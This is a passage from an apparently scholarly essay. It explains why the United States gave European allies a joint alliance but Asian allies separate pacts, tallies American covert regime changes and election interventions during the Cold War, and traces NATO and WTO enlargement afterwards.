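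Other cases fit the identity argument less well. Australia and New Zealand were democracies whose people were mostly of British descent, but they got the Pacific formula and no joint command. Latin Americans ranked low in the racial hierarchy that Hemmer and Katzenstein describe, but they got the stronger wording in 1947. Turkey, a mostly Muslim country with most of its land in Asia, entered NATO in 1952 with a full vote. Britain and France belonged to both NATO and SEATO, but Washington shared command with them only in NATO. Hemmer and Katzenstein admit that this last case is a problem and reply that Americans did not want to identify with European colonial rule in Asia. That is plausible, but it makes identity flexible enough to fit almost any result.

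The sense of an Atlantic community was also newer than its supporters claimed. American officials discussed a "European" alliance until March 1948, then switched to "North Atlantic" within months. They did so partly because Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, had recognized that Congress would accept an Atlantic commitment more readily than a European one. Officials promoted the idea of a community because they already wanted the alliance, and common ancestry and religion made that idea easy to accept.

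### Separate pacts as a means of control

Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, thinks Washington chose separate pacts in Asia to restrain its own allies. In *Powerplay*, Cha (2009) uses the title word for an unequal alliance that gives the stronger side "maximum control over the smaller ally's actions". He has in mind South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, and Taiwan's ruler, Chiang Kai-shek. Both were firm anti-communists, but Rhee wanted to conquer North Korea and Chiang wanted to retake mainland China, and either might have dragged the United States into a war.

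States usually keep some distance from a reckless ally. American leaders thought they could not, because they believed in the domino theory, which held that if one small country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. They expected to have to rescue Rhee or Chiang from any war either man started. In Cha and Myers's *Powerplay*, the transcript of a 2016 talk about Cha's later book on the subject, Cha explains that Washington therefore made these allies as dependent as it could and adjusted their aid when they misbehaved. For example, it held back aircraft from Chiang until he promised to stop paying guerrillas in Burma who were raiding China. Cha thinks such pressure works better one to one than through a "committee vote".

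The treaties with South Korea and Taiwan fit his argument well, because both covered only defence and came with American controls over the ally's use of force.

South Korea's treaty fits this pattern less well, because Rhee forced it on a reluctant Washington. In the spring of 1953 he demanded a defence pact in return for accepting an armistice in the Korean War, and on 22 May Eisenhower refused. On 18 June Rhee released 27,000 North Korean prisoners whose return the communist side had been demanding, which could have wrecked the talks. American officials considered arranging a coup against him, then decided to offer him the treaty instead. So a weak ally with no say in American decisions could still get its way by threatening to cause trouble, but its leader risked being overthrown by Washington, which no prime minister in NATO's core had to consider.

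Cha's argument is also weaker outside these two countries. Nobody feared that Australia, New Zealand or the Philippines would start a war with China. Cha treats Japan as a separate case, in which Washington wanted control because Japan was Asia's only potential great power and Washington could not risk losing it. That stretches "control" to cover two quite different worries.

West Germany is perhaps the best test, although Cha does not dwell on it. Like South Korea, it was half of a divided country and its government wanted reunification, but the Western allies restrained it inside NATO rather than through a separate pact. In the 1954 agreements that admitted it to NATO, it promised never to use force to reunify Germany. A wish to restrain an ally can therefore lead to either kind of alliance, so something else has to explain why Washington used NATO in Europe and separate pacts in Asia.

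### What allies would promise one another

A common alliance requires its members to defend one another, and most of America's Asian allies did not want to. Japan was the most important of them. In May 1950 its prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, sent his finance minister to tell the Americans privately that Japan would accept their bases after the occupation ended. When negotiators asked the following February whether Japan would join a regional pact, the Japanese side dismissed the idea at once. Japanese officials later said that Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war, barred Japan from sending troops abroad. In 1955 Japan's foreign minister offered to help defend American territory as far away as Guam, but not Korea or Taiwan, and his offer would eventually have required American troops to leave Japan.

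South Korea and Taiwan wanted a wider alliance. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, proposed several, but he refused to include Japan, and he wanted allies for an attack on the communist bloc. In October 1953 Taiwan offered him a defence treaty that other countries could join later. Rhee declined because he had just signed a defence treaty with the United States, and a second one would have added little.

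Izumikawa concludes from these episodes that an ally seeks protection where it gets the most in return for what it gives, which in Asia always meant the United States. Once an ally had an American guarantee, a promise from Seoul or Taipei added little and might drag it into a war. The stronger its tie to the United States became, the less it needed its neighbours. On this account, the hub-and-spokes system was unintended, though it suited the United States in some ways. Haggard and Kang (2025), in *East Asia in the World*, likewise stress that American power in the region depended on choices made by Asian governments as well as by the United States.

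Distrust of Japan helped to keep the allies apart, but it is only part of the explanation. When Dulles toured the region in early 1951, Australia and New Zealand told him that they did not want to be in a pact with Japan. But Germany's neighbours had as much reason to be afraid, and the United States pressed them to accept a German army in a way it never pressed Asians to accept a Japanese one. Nationalist China had suffered as badly as anyone from Japanese invasion, yet Chiang's government wanted Japan in a pact. SEATO was weak even though it left Japan out.

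*Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (Acharya 2005) gives more weight to ideas within the region, crediting a norm against collective defence that developed among Asian states. Acharya argues that many newly independent governments saw such pacts as a new form of Western control. This helps explain why countries like Indonesia, Burma and India refused to join any. It explains less about the states that did align with Washington, since South Korea gave up control of its army and Japan accepted foreign bases, and both concessions limited their independence more than a seat on an alliance council would have.

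Military strength does not explain the difference well either. By 1954 South Korea had twenty divisions, while Japan said it would raise at most 180,000 troops, and Washington left both out of SEATO. Europe was also weak in the late 1940s. But American officials expected the Europeans to recover and most of their Asian allies to stay weak, and that expectation may have mattered more than the size of their armies at the time. It rested partly on Europe's industrial past and partly, as Hemmer and Katzenstein argue, on the same prejudice.

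Cohen compares the two regions most directly and finds that they differed in what allies had done before Washington made any promise. Britain and France signed a defence treaty at Dunkirk in March 1947. A year later, at Brussels, they and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg promised to defend one another. British diplomats pleaded for an American commitment to come first, and Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, replied that they were asking him to "pour concrete before we see the blueprints". A leader that fears being dragged into a war has good reason to wait until its allies have promised to fight for one another, because they are then more likely to carry their share.

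Cohen argues that the Europeans made these promises because Soviet troops were already in eastern Germany and might plausibly occupy the rest of the continent. Australia and the Philippines were safer behind an ocean. In August 1945 Stalin ordered preparations to land three divisions on Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, but called them off after President Truman objected. Cohen thinks a Soviet foothold there would have frightened the Pacific allies into combining. Nobody can test that claim, but it helps separate the effect of geography from that of Soviet military action.

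This account has gaps too. Six of America's eleven original NATO allies (Canada, Denmark, Iceland, Italy, Norway and Portugal) were not in the Brussels pact. Cohen acknowledges this but argues that the five Brussels countries could not be safe without some of these territories, which had ports and airfields along the route from America. South Korea is harder to explain. North Korean and Chinese armies had each occupied Seoul within the previous three years, so it faced a more immediate threat than France did, yet it got a separate pact. For South Korea and Taiwan, Cohen accepts Cha's explanation.

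Together, Cohen and Izumikawa suggest that the order of events mattered a good deal. In Europe the United States held back its guarantee until the allies had promised to help one another. In Asia it gave out guarantees first, between 1951 and 1954, so by the time it asked its allies to cooperate, it had given away the main thing it could offer in return.

### Rules to shut out a rival

The explanations so far concern how Washington sorted its friends, but Lascurettes (2021) starts with its enemies. *The Life and Times of America's Liberal International Order*, which restates the argument of an earlier book, *Orders of Exclusion*, holds that powerful states rarely rewrite the rules of world politics unless they see a serious threat coming, and that they then choose rules that hurt the state they fear. At Utrecht in 1713, for example, Britain got the other powers to reject territorial gains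 made through royal marriages, because that was how Louis XIV of France liked to expand.

Lascurettes uses this argument to explain NATO's form as well as its existence. The United States insisted more than the Europeans did on an alliance based on consent and shared values. In 1948 American officials worried less about a Soviet invasion than about communist parties inside Western Europe, and they thought an alliance of free countries would strengthen those parties' opponents. It would also look better than the bloc Stalin was building by force. In this account, consulting allies was a way to compete with the Soviet Union, which did not consult its own. Lovett said the pact would lose much of its "moral strength" if it seemed aimed only at the Soviet Union.

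This explains well why the United States might bind itself without being especially generous, and it fits Ikenberry's mechanism, since the contrast with Moscow worked only if the consultation was real. It also explains why Washington kept out most of the states it did, since they were communist. But it cannot explain why Washington treated some allies differently from others. The United States faced the same rival in Asia, where the danger from domestic communist movements was if anything greater. By the same logic, a consensual Asian alliance would have embarrassed Moscow and Beijing and answered the charge that America was another colonial power.

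### Whether members had to be democracies

Lascurettes lists democracy as one of the rules of membership in the Western order. The preamble to the North Atlantic Treaty mentions it, and all the founders except Salazar's Portugal were democracies. Portugal's government knew how valuable its air bases in the Azores were. In 1961 the Kennedy administration voted against Portugal at the United Nations over its colonial war in Angola. But the lease on the Azores base was due to expire at the end of 1962, and Washington soon softened its criticism, which suggests that a dictatorship with something to withhold could influence American policy more than many democracies could.

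Turkey joined NATO in 1952, soon after its first peaceful change of government through an election. The army took power in 1960 and again in 1980, and Turkey remained a member both times. Greek colonels seized power in 1967 and ruled for seven years. The United States suspended deliveries of heavy weapons to them but resumed them in 1970, and Greece stayed in the alliance throughout. Greece left NATO's military command for six years after Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, but by then it had returned to civilian rule.

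The Council of Europe, which promotes human rights and does not include the United States, treated the colonels differently. Several democracies brought a case against Greece there, and Greece withdrew in December 1969 when it was about to be suspended. European governments could enforce a democratic rule when they wanted to. NATO had no procedure for expelling a member, and Washington did not want to expel a country that offered bases in the eastern Mediterranean.

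Spain's exclusion shows that regime type still mattered. Francisco Franco's dictatorship was as anti-communist as Salazar's, and Spain was better placed for air bases, but several European members would not accept a ruler whom Hitler and Mussolini had helped to power. The United States signed a separate deal for bases in 1953, and Spain joined NATO only in 1982, after it had become a democracy. For almost thirty years, Spain was tied to the United States much as an Asian partner was. The other members, rather than Washington, had kept it out of NATO, which is another example of how a common body limits its leader.

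Outside Europe, democracy made little visible difference to a country's place in the American-led order. The Philippines kept its treaty with Washington after Marcos imposed martial law in 1972. Indonesia was formally neutral under Suharto, whose rise to power followed the mass killing of suspected communists in 1965, but it still became a valued American partner. Staniland notes that South Korea and Taiwan spent long periods under autocrats while they were American allies. Democratic India chose to stay out of American alliances, while neighbouring Pakistan remained in SEATO after a general took over in 1958.

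### Which factors decided a country's place

No single factor explains all these cases, partly because countries could get an American guarantee without getting a say in decisions. Threat and usefulness best explain the guarantees. Before war broke out in Korea in June 1950, Washington had judged South Korea and Taiwan to be of little strategic value, but within five years it had defense treaties with both.

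It is harder to explain how much say each ally got, because the two likeliest causes, identity and bargaining power, usually went together. The countries that American officials regarded as kin were mostly the ones they expected to be strong again. Australia and Japan help to separate these causes. American officials saw Australians as kin, but Australia had little power and got the Pacific formula. Japan seemed foreign to them but was potentially powerful, and as it recovered it got better terms, including the right to consultation in the 1960 treaty. Both cases suggest that bargaining power mattered more than identity, though neither country got anything like NATO's command.

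The argument that Europe got NATO because it had more bargaining power can become circular if that power is inferred from the result. What each country could do alone does not explain the inclusion of Luxembourg, or of Iceland, which has no army. The argument works much better if bargaining power includes the ability to act together, which these small states gained by joining a group that Washington could not easily divide. Prejudice may still have affected how hard American officials worked to create such a group in Asia.

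| Factor | Cases it fits | Cases it does not fit | How well it sorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threat | Communist states outside; guarantees for South Korea and Taiwan after the Korean War began | South Korea faced an immediate threat but got no common body | Well for guarantees, poorly for voice |
| Usefulness | Portugal, Iceland, Turkey, Japan | Philippine bases brought little voice; Spain waited until 1982 | Well for guarantees and aid, poorly for voice |
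| Regime type | Most NATO founders; Spain's late entry | Portugal; Greece under the colonels; Marcos and Suharto; democratic Japan in a separate pact | Poorly, except where other members enforced it |
| Identity | Readiness to share command with Europeans but not Asians | Australia and New Zealand; Turkey; the Rio Treaty's strong wording | Fairly well for voice, with serious exceptions |
| Bargaining power | Europeans and Canada acting together; Japan's better terms in 1960; Portugal's Azores lease | South Korea won a treaty in 1953 but little voice | Best for voice, if it includes the ability to combine |

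## Coups, election interference and war outside the club

A seat on NATO's council gave a government some influence over American policy, and it may also have protected that government from American attempts to remove it. Porter and other critics cite well-known interventions, but a defender can point to countries that Washington left alone. Two political scientists, Lindsey O'Rourke and Dov Levin, have tried to find every case, so a reader can check roughly where the interventions took place.

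### How O'Rourke counted regime changes

In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) set out to record every American attempt between 1947 and 1989 to replace another country's leaders. She calls an attempt overt if Washington openly used military force and covert if it did not acknowledge its role. The covert methods include killing a leader, sponsoring a coup, arming rebels and secretly paying for a party's election campaign. She worked from thousands of declassified American documents and required at least three for each case.

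Her total is cautious because of how she counts. She counts campaigns against a country rather than single operations, so the plots to kill Fidel Castro and the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs belong to the same campaign. She leaves out secret help that kept a friendly government in power, such as the support that Washington reportedly gave the Saudi royal family. She also leaves out coups that American officials may have known about or welcomed but, on her reading of the documents, did not help to plan or carry out, such as those in Greece in 1967 and Argentina in 1976.

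She finds 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. American-backed forces took power in 25 of the covert attempts, or 39 per cent, and in four of the overt ones. The United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert attempts, and at least six of those aimed to replace a liberal democracy with an authoritarian government. Only eight attempts aimed to make an authoritarian state democratic. Being a democracy gave a government little protection. Democracies were 28 per cent of the covert targets and 34 per cent of the world's governments over the period, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

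In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues 2021), the reviewer Ryan Grauer praises this evidence but wonders why leaders who weighed consequences as carefully as O'Rourke claims kept using a method that usually failed. O'Rourke's answer is that secrecy made failure seem less damaging. She finds that the norm against intervention did not stop American officials from intervening, but led them to hide what they were doing. This concealment is a problem for Ikenberry's view that other governments can trust a democracy partly because they can see what it decides. The secrecy also often failed, since somebody publicly accused Washington at the time in more than 70 per cent of the covert cases.

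### Where the attempts fell

The table groups O'Rourke's covert cases by target. Here, the club means the NATO allies, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. "Rivals" are the countries she lists as military opponents of the United States or members of an opposing alliance, mostly the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. Cuba and Nicaragua appear in two of her lists because American efforts against them began before they allied with Moscow. The table lists each only once, among the other outsiders.

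| Target | Covert attempts | Election interference only | Help for a democratic opposition only | Coup, assassination or armed rebels | American-backed side took power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club: France, Italy (twice), Japan, Portugal | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Rivals | 21 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Other outsiders | 38 | 7 | 6 | 25 | 18 |
| Total | 64 | 12 | 7 | 45 | 25 |

The United States secretly funded election campaigns inside the club, but O'Rourke found no case in which it backed a coup or armed rebels there. It backed one or the other in about two-thirds of its attempts at regime change in outside countries that were not yet rivals. The six overt attempts were also all outside the club, in North Korea, Lebanon, the Dominican Republic, Grenada, Libya and Panama.

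The contrast may be even sharper than the table shows. In France, Italy and Japan the United States helped ruling parties stay in office, which O'Rourke acknowledges could be called maintaining a regime rather than changing it. She includes these cases because a free election is a scheduled chance to change the government. The French and first Italian campaigns also began in 1947, two years before NATO existed.

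An alliance with the United States was not enough to protect a government. O'Rourke's success rates imply 23 covert attempts against countries she codes as American allies, and at least 18 of those were outside the club. Most were presumably in Latin America, whose governments had a guarantee but little say. The difference between allies with more and less say fits the pattern better than a division between friends and enemies.

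Most countries outside the club never appear on her list. Excluding Tibet and the separate Soviet republics, it includes 43 of them. About 140 such countries existed by 1989, so the United States tried to change the government in roughly three out of ten. Mexico had nationalised American oil companies in 1938 and Peru's military rulers seized American firms in the 1960s, yet neither became a target. Nor did communist Yugoslavia after its break with Stalin. Inside the club, the United States interfered in four of eighteen countries, or about two out of ten. Its treatment of the two groups therefore differed more in the methods it used than in how likely it was to interfere at all.

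The table cannot prove that membership caused the milder treatment. Club members were richer and better governed than most outsiders, which made coups harder to arrange. They also mostly elected governments that Washington liked, so Washington had fewer reasons to act against them. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. The table may also omit successful operations against allies, because officials would guard those secrets most carefully.

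### Interference in elections

Levin's data cover a milder form of interference and come closer to contradicting the idea of a boundary. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin 2016) counts cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately tried to help or hurt one side in another country's national election. The act had to carry a real or possible cost, so secret campaign money or a public threat to cut off aid counted, but a friendly photograph with a candidate did not. Levin checked American cases against declassified records and congressional inquiries, and most Soviet ones against notes that the KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin had smuggled to the West.

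Levin found 117 interventions, 81 of them American and 36 Soviet or Russian. Together the two powers intervened in about one of every nine competitive national elections, and voters were unaware of nearly two-thirds of the interventions when they voted. Levin counts each election separately, whereas O'Rourke treats several elections in a country as one campaign. Their lists also overlap, so the totals cannot be added together. Levin names the five countries in which each power intervened most often, which makes it possible to sort the interventions partly by country.

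| Intervening power | All interventions | Club members in its top five | Outsiders in its top five | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 | Italy 8, Japan 5 | Israel 4, Laos 4, Sri Lanka 4 | 56 |
| Soviet Union or Russia | 36 | West Germany 5, Italy 4, France 2 | Finland 4, India 2 | 19 |

The two countries where the United States interfered most often were both in the club, and they account for 16 per cent of its interventions. The club's true share is probably higher, since some of the 56 unsorted cases may also concern members. The totals are also minimums. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extended the data to 2014, rechecked the earlier years, and raised the number of cases by 37 per cent.

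Italy's election of April 1948 is the best-known example. American officials feared that an alliance of communists and socialists would win. Levin told The Real News that they thought this would end Italian democracy and turn the country into a Soviet ally. The CIA secretly paid the Christian Democrats and other centrist parties. In public, Washington warned that Marshall aid would stop if the communists won, and it backed Italy's claim to the disputed port of Trieste. The Soviet Union was helping the left-wing alliance. The Christian Democrats won 48.5 per cent of the vote and a majority of seats in the lower house.

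In Japan, the CIA funded the conservative Liberal Democratic Party and, for a time, moderates it hoped to split from the Socialist opposition. The State Department acknowledged the programme in 2006. O'Rourke dates American interference in Japanese elections from 1952 to 1968. The conservatives were well ahead of their opponents for most of that time, and she doubts that the money decided who governed.

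So membership in the club did not fully protect a country's politics from interference. But voters can still choose when one side has secret funding. Levin estimates that an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three percentage points on average, enough to change a close result, but the loser could still run again. Levin (2014), in *'George Washington Must Go'*, also notes that very few of these interventions involved physical harm to candidates or military force. Italy's communists lost in 1948 but stayed legal, sat in parliament and governed large cities for decades.

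It is harder to know what Washington would have done if the communists had won. In March 1948 Kennan suggested that the Italian government might do better to ban the Communist Party before the vote, although he expected this to cause a civil war and perhaps bring American troops back to Italy. Washington did not take his advice. Since the communists never won a national election in Italy, France or Japan, the United States never had to decide whether to accept such a result inside the club, as it failed to do in Chile.

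### Four governments outside the club

**Iran, 1953.** The plan to remove Mossadegh started with the British. O'Rourke finds that Truman approved covert action in 1952, but Eisenhower's administration carried it out. The first attempt failed on the night of 15 August 1953, when Mossadegh's guards arrested the officer who brought the shah's order dismissing him. The shah fled abroad, and CIA headquarters was ready to give up. Four days later, crowds, some organised by paid CIA agents, joined army units in taking control of Tehran. Historians still argue over how much of this the Americans arranged and how much Iranian officers and clerics did for their own reasons. The shah returned and ruled as an autocrat until the revolution of 1979.

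Five American companies got a 40 per cent share in the consortium that then ran Iran's oil industry. O'Rourke doubts that oil was the main motive, because American officials had been willing to accept nationalisation if Britain and Iran could agree on terms.

**Guatemala, 1954.** Jacobo Arbenz won the 1950 presidential election. His land reform took unused land from big estates, including those of the American-owned United Fruit Company. In August 1953 Eisenhower approved a CIA operation against him. The following June a few hundred exiles under Carlos Castillo Armas crossed the border from Honduras. CIA pilots dropped bombs, and a CIA radio station broadcast claims of a much larger rebel army. Guatemala's officers would not fight for Arbenz because they feared that American troops would come next. He resigned on 27 June.

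Guatemala had asked the UN Security Council for help. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, told Britain and France that if they took Guatemala's side, the United States would feel free to oppose them in their colonial disputes over Egypt and North Africa. Both abstained, and the Council voted five to four not to take up the complaint. This is unusually direct evidence that the club's members could maintain good relations with each other at an outsider's expense.

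Castillo Armas reversed the land reform and banned the Communist Party. A civil war began in 1960 and lasted 36 years. A UN-backed commission later estimated that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared, and it blamed the state for the great majority of the abuses.

**Indonesia, 1965–66.** O'Rourke lists a failed American attempt to remove President Sukarno in the 1950s, partly by arming rebels, but not the much bloodier events of 1965–66. On the night of 30 September 1965 a group of junior officers seized and killed six generals. General Suharto took command of the army and blamed the Indonesian Communist Party, which had about three million members. Over the next few months soldiers and militias killed at least several hundred thousand people, and many historians put the number at half a million or more.

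American diplomats gave the Indonesian army the names of thousands of communists, and Washington supplied radio equipment and money for the army's campaign while its embassy was reporting the killings. By March 1966 Suharto had taken most of Sukarno's powers. A count of American plots leaves this case out because nobody has shown that the United States planned Suharto's rise, and the army had already begun to act when Washington helped it. But far more people died than in most of those plots, so the number of plots is a poor guide to the harm that outsiders suffered.

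**Chile, 1973.** Chile was a long-standing democracy with an American defence guarantee under the Rio Treaty. According to O'Rourke, the United States paid more than half the cost of Eduardo Frei's winning presidential campaign in 1964. Salvador Allende, a socialist, came first in the next election, in September 1970, with about 36 per cent of the vote. Richard Nixon ordered the CIA to keep him from taking office. The agency encouraged officers to stage a coup, and one group of plotters killed the army's commander, René Schneider, who had insisted on obeying the constitution. Chile's Congress confirmed Allende anyway.

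Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in a secret memorandum that the United States was "strongly on record in support of self-determination" and would do itself serious harm by appearing to violate that principle, but that doing nothing might look weak. Nixon's government cut off loans and secretly paid opposition parties and newspapers. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces seized power, and Allende died during the attack on the presidential palace. General Augusto Pinochet ruled until 1990, and his government killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people.

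A Senate committee found in 1975 that Washington had wanted a coup in Chile, but it found no evidence of direct American involvement in the 1973 coup. O'Rourke counts Chile as a success because she treats everything from 1962 to 1973 as one campaign, so her coding is weak evidence that the United States caused the coup itself. The orders of 1970 are much stronger evidence of American interference, since they show a president trying to cancel the result of an ally's election.

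### Vietnam, and allies who said no

The United States fought its largest war of the period in Vietnam. It supported South Vietnam against communist rebels and North Vietnam, sent combat units in 1965, and had more than 540,000 troops there by 1969. About 58,000 Americans died. Estimates of Vietnamese deaths range from about one million to more than three million. American bombing also killed many people in Laos and Cambodia.

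South Vietnam depended on American protection but had little control over it. In 1963 President Ngo Dinh Diem resisted American pressure to change his handling of Buddhist protests and to remove his brother from power. Kennedy's officials encouraged a group of generals to overthrow him. The generals also killed him, which O'Rourke thinks Washington had not intended. She argues that the coup weakened the government it was meant to save and drew the United States further into the war.

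Club members could defy Washington with much less risk. Lyndon Johnson repeatedly asked Britain to send troops to Vietnam, but Prime Minister Harold Wilson refused and the alliance continued. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American forces to leave the country within about a year, and Johnson complied. A year earlier, he had sent more than 20,000 troops to the Dominican Republic, saying he had to prevent another communist government in the Caribbean.

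France had nuclear weapons and the Dominican Republic did not, so the difference in their treatment could reflect power as much as membership. New Zealand is a better test because it was militarily weak. In 1985 its government refused entry to an American warship that might have been carrying nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan's administration suspended its promise to defend New Zealand but left the country's government alone. Two years earlier, the administration had invaded Grenada, an island of about 100,000 people, after a violent split in its Marxist government. The two cases still differ in more than membership, because New Zealand had shown no sign of joining the Soviet side. But New Zealand was not treated as Grenada was, even though it was also weak.

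### Nicaragua v. United States

If institutions constrained how the United States treated countries outside the club, the International Court of Justice should have been one of them. It is the UN's main court for disputes between states, and it can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its authority. In 1946 the United States agreed in advance to let the court decide most disputes with other states that made the same promise, an arrangement known as compulsory jurisdiction. Washington also promised to give six months' notice before ending the arrangement.

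On 9 April 1984 Nicaragua sued, complaining that the CIA had mined its harbours and that the United States was arming and training the contras, rebels fighting its left-wing Sandinista government. Three days earlier, expecting the case, the American secretary of state, George Shultz, had told the UN that the 1946 promise no longer covered disputes with Central American countries, with immediate effect. The judges ruled in November that the six months' notice still applied and that they could hear the case. In January 1985 the United States stopped taking part, and in October it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction altogether.

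On 27 June 1986 the court ruled, by 12 votes to 3 on the main points, that the United States had broken international law by mining the harbours, attacking Nicaraguan targets and supporting the contras. The United States had argued that it was helping to defend El Salvador, where rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua, but the judges rejected this argument. They ordered the United States to stop and to pay compensation. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had approved 100 million dollars in new aid to the contras.

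Nicaragua could enforce the ruling only through the Security Council. In October 1986 eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance. Britain, France and Thailand abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The United States supported the coalition that won Nicaragua's 1990 election, and in 1991 the new government dropped the claim for compensation.

In its defense, the United States had accepted more than most great powers ever did. The Soviet Union had never agreed to compulsory jurisdiction, and France had withdrawn its own acceptance in 1974 after Australia and New Zealand sued over its nuclear tests. But a promise to accept a court's decisions has little value if a state can withdraw it when it expects to lose. Washington behaved differently toward a club member at about the same time. In October 1984 a panel of the same court divided the fishing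 grounds and seabed of the Gulf of Maine between the United States and Canada, and both countries accepted the line. The stakes were much lower and both governments had asked for the ruling, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

Nicaragua got more help from the American Congress than from the court. Congress restricted aid to the contras from 1982 and banned military aid in 1984, partly because American churches and campaigners had lobbied against the war. This fits Deudney and Ikenberry's argument that outsiders can find allies inside a divided government. But White House officials secretly kept the contras supplied, partly with profits from arms sales to Iran, and Congress restored military aid in 1986.

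### Was it all a contest with Moscow?

Defenders of these interventions usually argue that the Soviet Union was also trying to decide who governed these countries, and that Washington would have lost if it had held back. O'Rourke's evidence supports part of this. She writes that in almost every case where the United States targeted a non-aligned government, the Soviet Union was secretly supporting the other side. In Angola and Afghanistan, Soviet weapons or troops were a large part of the conflict.

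The defence is weaker for elections. Former officials often say they interfered because the other side was already doing so. Levin checked for Soviet interference wherever he found American interference, and vice versa, but found only seven elections in which both powers had intervened, including Italy in 1948 and Chile in 1970. Some officials may have wrongly believed that Moscow was involved, but actual Soviet interference cannot explain most of the American cases.

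It also works poorly in Latin America. O'Rourke classes eighteen of her covert cases there and in the Caribbean as hegemonic, meaning that Washington wanted to keep its neighbours politically subordinate. She traces this aim to the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, in which the United States warned European powers to stay out of the Americas. Of these targets, only Cuba and Nicaragua received significant Soviet military aid, and in both cases the United States had tried to remove the government before it formally allied with Moscow.

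In Guatemala the communists held four seats in Congress and no cabinet posts, though Arbenz took their advice. Eisenhower approved the operation to overthrow Arbenz nine months before a shipload of Czechoslovak weapons arrived in May 1954. José Manuel Fortuny, the Guatemalan communist leader, doubted that United Fruit was the real reason for the overthrow, saying that "they would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas". In the Dominican Republic and Haiti, Washington turned against Rafael Trujillo and François Duvalier, two anti-communist dictators, because it feared their misrule would lead to revolutions like Cuba's.

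Officials worried that these countries might later side with Moscow, and O'Rourke thinks the domino theory led them to treat small disputes as serious threats. One can therefore still call this a contest with Moscow, but that reasoning would excuse action against almost any weak government, whatever the Soviet Union was doing at the time.

Rivalry with Moscow does not explain why the methods differed either. After the war, the communist parties of France and Italy had close ties to Moscow and won at least about a fifth of the vote. By that measure the danger was far greater in Italy than in Guatemala, yet Washington used money and threats in Italy and a rebel army in Guatemala. The reason may be Italy's membership in the club, or it may be that Italy already had a large pro-American party that could win an election, which made a coup unnecessary. O'Rourke finds that American leaders generally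 supported democracy where they thought most voters shared their interests, and backed generals or dictators where they thought only a minority did. By her account, Italians kept their elections partly because they voted the way Washington wanted.

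## How the boundary moved after the Cold War

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and the contest that had helped decide who got an American guarantee was over. If Washington had kept countries out because they were communist or leaned towards Moscow, it now had much less reason to. Most of Europe's former communist states joined the order over the next thirty years, but they found the trade system easier to enter than the alliance. Russia never got an American guarantee.

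### The states that came in

NATO had 16 members in 1989. East Germany entered in October 1990 by becoming part of the Federal Republic, which added territory but no new member. NATO's *Enlargement and Article 10* (2024) lists the seven rounds of enlargement that followed.

| Year | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Czechia, Hungary, Poland | 19 |
| 2004 | Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 26 |
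| 2009 | Albania, Croatia | 28 |
| 2017 | Montenegro | 29 |
| 2020 | North Macedonia | 30 |
| 2023 | Finland | 31 |
| 2024 | Sweden | 32 |

Fourteen of the sixteen countries that joined NATO after the Cold War had been under communist rule, three of them as part of the Soviet Union. France left NATO's joint command in 1966 and returned in 2009 (NATO, 2024).

The entry test also changed. In a study published in 1995, the allies asked applicants for a working democracy, a market economy, fair treatment of minorities and democratic control of the army. By NATO's own account, "strategic considerations were at the forefront" in the Cold War rounds of enlargement. Salazar's Portugal could not have passed the 1995 test. Allison and Mearsheimer would both expect this change, because without a Soviet threat the allies were freer to care how an applicant governed itself.

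NATO members kept their say over who joined even when the United States had no rival of comparable strength. In 2008 George W. Bush wanted to put Ukraine and Georgia on a formal path to membership, but Germany and France refused. The allies compromised by declaring that both countries would join but setting no date, and neither has joined. Greece delayed North Macedonia's entry until 2020 because of a dispute over its name, and Turkey and Hungary held up Sweden's for more than a year and a half. These delays are fairly good evidence for Ikenberry's argument, because no Soviet threat was forcing Washington to defer to its allies.

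The United States had 18 partners in the club at the end of the Cold War, counting Japan, Australia and New Zealand, and 34 by 2024. All the newcomers were European. The North Atlantic Treaty allows only European states to join, and Washington offered nothing similar elsewhere, so South Korea and the Philippines kept their separate pacts even after becoming democracies.

Trade opened much further. According to the WTO (2025), its members accounted for 87 per cent of world trade in 1995 and more than 98 per cent thirty years later. The WTO started with 128 members, and one of its databases lists 38 that have joined since, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Ukraine. China joined in December 2001 and Russia in August 2012, according to *WTO加盟交渉の現状*, a survey of the accession talks by Japan's trade ministry (METI).

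Countries joining the World Trade Organization had to bargain with existing members, who could ask for promises that the founders had never made. China negotiated for fifteen years and Russia for nineteen. China's terms let importing countries restrict its textiles until the end of 2008, although quotas on other members' textiles ended in 2005. Membership gave Russia little protection after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the United States withdrew most-favoured-nation treatment from Russian goods, much as it had done with Czechoslovak goods in 1951.

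For a time the WTO bound its strongest member, the United States, more tightly than GATT had. A government that lost a case under GATT could block the ruling, but a WTO ruling stood unless every member, including the winner, agreed to drop it. In 2003 the United States lost a case over its steel tariffs and withdrew them. China and Brazil were among the countries that had complained, so countries outside the Western club had used the rules against Washington and won. The European Union's threat to retaliate probably did more than their complaints to bring about the withdrawal, however. Donald Trump's first administration later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear an appeal.

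### Russia outside NATO, and China's votes

Russia joined the IMF in 1992 and, in the late 1990s, joined seven large industrial democracies to form the G8. The seven suspended Russia in 2014 over its seizure of Crimea. Russia never entered NATO, although American officials considered admitting it.

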